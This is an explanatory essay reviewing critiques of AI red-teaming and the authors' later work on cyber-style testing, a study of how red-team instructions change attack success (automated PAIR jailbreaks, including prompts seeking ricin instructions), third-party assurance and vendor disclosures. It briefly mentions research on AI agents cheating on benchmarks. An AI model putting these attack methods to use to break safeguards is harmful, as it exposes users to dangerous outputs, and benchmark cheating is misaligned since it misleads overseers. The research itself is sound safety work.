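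California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, does more for the public. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law does not require red-teaming, and because it focuses on catastrophic risk, it does not cover everyday harms such as discriminatory answers.

There is pressure for national rules in the United States too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, among other things. He also wants outside evaluators to have the kind of access employees have, and says Anthropic has begun working with some.

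### A pause on releases

Amodei's essay is also relevant to the finding that none of the six exercises had stopped a release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. The pause shows that a leading developer will hold models back, at least for a time, despite the commercial cost.

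The pause is consistent with the earlier finding, which was about what happened after six particular exercises. It applies to a whole class of models, and Anthropic attributed it to the general state of its safeguards. Red-team results may or may not have contributed to that judgement. Feffer and colleagues doubted that an internal team would ever recommend blocking a release, and the pause alone does not show whether one did. To find out, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's testers found, what they recommended and who made the decision.

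## How the critique connects to the authors' later work on testing, audit and governance

### Learning from cybersecurity

In July 2025, Sinha, Feffer, Heidari and four colleagues returned to red-teaming in a Software Engineering Institute report, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, which compares AI red-teaming with cyber red-teaming, the security practice it was named after. They and others then built on the comparison in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming rather than a separate field.

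Their main evidence is a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, comparing which stages of an attack each group described. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None covered pre-engagement (agreeing goals and rules with the system's owner), scanning for ways in, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

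The split may be this clean partly because of how the reviewers sorted the papers, since they could easily have classed a paper about a security team attacking a language model as AI research. Practice is also less divided than the literature. Microsoft's AI red team, for instance, found outdated software in a video service, which is an ordinary security flaw. Still, the gap fits the two criticisms that Carnegie Mellon University (2026) draws from the report in a set of slides: red teams attack the model instead of the system around it, and they rarely connect their findings to real-world harm.

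The case for merging the fields is that attackers ignore the boundary between them. A thief who wants a bank's customer records does not care whether the weak point is the chatbot or the server behind it. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt three habits from security:

- **Realistic threat models.** Some jailbreak researchers count it as a success when a model produces forbidden information, without checking whether an attacker could find the same information through a web search.
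- **Rules of engagement.** The team and the system's owner agree in advance on scope, threat model, legal protection and disclosure. This would settle many of the points in the 2024 question bank before testing starts.
- **Coordinated disclosure.** After Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reveal training data, OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too.

Security teams would also have to change, because many AI flaws have no patch. Researchers have tried for over a decade to stop small alterations to images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress. Security engineers already handle a few problems like this, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors, by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with systems designed to stay secure even when the model fails.

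Opponents of a merger think software and AI differ in kind. They want separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who report AI flaws, and they worry that security procedures would impose the wrong structure while AI changes fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind, even if the systems do. They add that someone has to test the whole system, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system and good controls can make a system secure despite insecure components.

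This reply is convincing about attackers but less so about harm that needs no attacker. If a bank's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names, the red team has no adversary to imitate. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI causes social harms outside the usual scope of security work, and suggest consulting psychologists, sociologists and other experts about those harms. But they also tell red teams to prioritise the host's goals. That makes sense when a company hires testers to secure its own product. It would not help the public learn about a harm the company preferred to leave out of scope.

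### How instructions change what testers find

Feffer and Heidari, with seven co-authors, four of them at Google, have since studied how much a red team's results depend on its instructions. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, they reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identified thirteen dimensions on which instructions vary. Some instructions were a single sentence, while others were more than 500 words long. Some testers were told only to make the AI behave badly, while others were given one area of risk, divided into categories. The other dimensions include the testers' expertise, time and pay, and what they must not do.

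The researchers then ran an experiment in which AI models did both the attacking and the judging. They started from the instructions for five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in all. For harm to people's bodies, the broadest version mentioned only "physical harm", the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

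For each set, an attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 prompts, which the researchers used against five models with publicly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. They kept the attacking model, its settings and the attack method the same throughout. In this method, known as PAIR, the attacker repeatedly refines a prompt to make it more effective. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. After discarding failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results.

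| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The overall figures for detail are misleading because only psychological harm followed the pattern of falling and then rising, with success going from 20.7% at the lowest level of detail to 16.0% and then 22.7%. Success fell at every step for the other two kinds of harm, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. The best-defended models may recognise a blunt request. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks seeking physical harm in general worked 13.9% of the time, but those seeking ricin instructions worked only 5.3% of the time. An organiser therefore can't assume that giving more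 specific instructions will reveal more faults, or fewer.

Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect. Long instructions did best in the raw figures, but short ones did better once the researchers controlled for other differences between the attacks. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful context, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. They also think an example gives the attacker something to copy, whereas a formal definition of harm may prompt a refusal.

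The researchers judged the size of these effects by comparing them with the effect of changing the model under attack. Switching the model typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and switching the kind of harm changed them by about 1.24, so the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The four properties in the table explained about 6% of the variation in results, and adding the model, the kind of harm and the original template raised this to only about 10%.

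The experiment also could not test everything that the word "framing" in the title implies. In psychology, a framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. A request for ricin instructions is a different problem from a request for physical harm in general. Length, examples and definitions are closer to framing, but the researchers recorded these after the rewriting instead of varying them deliberately. Whether a set had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original templates it came from. Although there are 20,812 results, comparing instructions with and without examples therefore amounts to comparing five documents that also differ in other ways.

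The researchers repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model, one of the most advanced available. Success rates rose across the same five targets when this model wrote the attacks and fell when it was the target. The main patterns held both times, so they are not specific to one weak attacker. But the repeat used the same five templates, so it can't separate the effect of examples from the other differences between the templates.

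It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. The five templates were written for human testers, who might skim a long document, get bored or chase a prize. The researchers say that simulations cannot replace studies of people. They used only one moderately strong attack method, and a stronger one might depend less on its instructions. Using a single AI judge kept the standard consistent, but any bias it had would affect every result, and the pass mark was the same for mild and severe harms.

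Even with these limits, the study strengthens the case for publishing instructions. The question bank includes a question about the instructions testers received, but the shorter list of what every public report should contain omits them. A company could give its testers instructions unlikely to produce a high attack success rate, report the low rate, and still meet that minimum. The researchers now say that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions. Where the exact wording would help attackers, they suggest describing the instructions on the thirteen dimensions instead.

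### What evidence an outsider can trust

Readers of a red-team report must take much of it on trust, and Heidari has studied the same problem elsewhere in AI governance. According to a biography on a West Virginia University website, Heidari's overall aim is a robust system of AI governance, and the current focus is evaluating the risks and benefits of general-purpose systems. In three recent projects, Heidari and colleagues examined the tools companies use to govern AI, a way for outsiders to assess a system, and what sellers disclose when a public agency asks.

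Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed tools such as checklists, questionnaires and software for detecting bias. They began with 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools, which they sorted by who would use each one and which stage of an AI system's life it addressed. Two of them labelled a sample independently and reported close agreement, scoring 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 2024 red-teaming survey included no agreement score.

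Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. Even that count is generous, because a worked example about an imaginary company qualified as evidence. Of those 82 tools, 78% addressed the work of developers, but only 11% addressed end users and 9.8% the communities an AI system affects. Just 17.1% covered the early decision about whether an AI system was worth building. By the standard Kuehnert and colleagues use, the red-teaming question bank is also unvalidated. They warn that unvalidated tools can create a false sense of assurance, which is close to the complaint about security theater.

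Even with a better tool, a company would still be assessing itself. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) drew on accounting to design a process for outside assessors. They use "audit" for a check on whether a system's results break the rules, and where, usually after launch. "Assurance" also covers how an organisation built the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. Assessors interview everyone from executives to end users, examine the data, code and documents, and grade each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One of the four possible overall verdicts is that the assessors did not have enough access to judge. Red-team reports would be more informative if testers could publish that verdict too.

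Kim and colleagues tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, interviewing eleven people in total. At the firm, they learned that managers had wanted to be seen doing something with AI and that the team had built a tool "no one was asking for". It was never deployed. Talking to the intended users before building the tool might have revealed that problem, which attacking the underlying model would not have done.

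The trials tested only half of the design, because Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system. They assessed how people said they had worked, but not what the systems did. They also ran the trials themselves. Most of the six outside experts they consulted thought the process was sound, but one said it was less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind that red teams usually test. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. PwC, an accounting firm and one of the project's sponsors, sells assurance services and could profit if the practice spread.

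NIST and the AI measurement research centre it runs jointly with Carnegie Mellon also funded some of this research. The centre's publication list includes the 2025 comparison with cybersecurity. NIST had earlier asked the public how to red-team AI, and it then funded some of the people who had criticised the practice. A later list from Carnegie Mellon has 14 publications from the first half of 2026, on subjects such as how to stop AI agents from cheating on benchmarks and what human expertise adds to red-teaming.

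The third project bears most directly on the 2024 proposals, because it examines companies' answers to a public list of questions about their own AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that want to sell AI systems to its members to fill in a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

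Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that did not say what the images showed. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though most of these mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave numbers that readers could not check, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public test dataset.

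There are explanations other than dishonesty. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they wrote to a government could reach their competitors through public records laws. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. Some treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, and at least one official was happy with that, saying they cared whether a system solved their problem, not how it worked. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to start a conversation with a vendor, then rely on independent audits, trials and tests to judge quality.

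Public red-teaming reports could easily have the same gaps. If companies answered the question bank voluntarily and in public, they would probably write freely about the purpose of an exercise and say little about failures, fixes and costs. The comparison is imperfect because the vendors interviewed worked for firms of at most 200 people, while large AI developers have more staff to write reports and more outsiders examining what they publish. But large developers also have competitors and lawyers, which may make them more reluctant to disclose problems. The FactSheets suggest that a standard list of questions won't produce useful answers unless someone outside the company can ask follow-up questions and check the replies.

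### Lipton on interpretability

Lipton did not co-write any of these later papers, but had examined a similar problem years before the red-teaming critique. In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016), Lipton observed that researchers often called a machine-learning model "interpretable" without saying what they meant. Some meant that a person could understand how the model worked, while others meant that it came with after-the-fact explanations of its outputs. A model can have the second property without the first, and Lipton warned that a plausible explanation can mislead people about how the model reached its answer.

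Like "interpretable," "red-teamed" is a selling point that sounds reassuring before anyone has said what it means. Lipton asked researchers to state which kind of interpretability they were claiming and to show that their model had it. Feffer and colleagues needed to ask for more than a definition, because red-teaming is an activity rather than a property of a model, and its value depends on how people do it.
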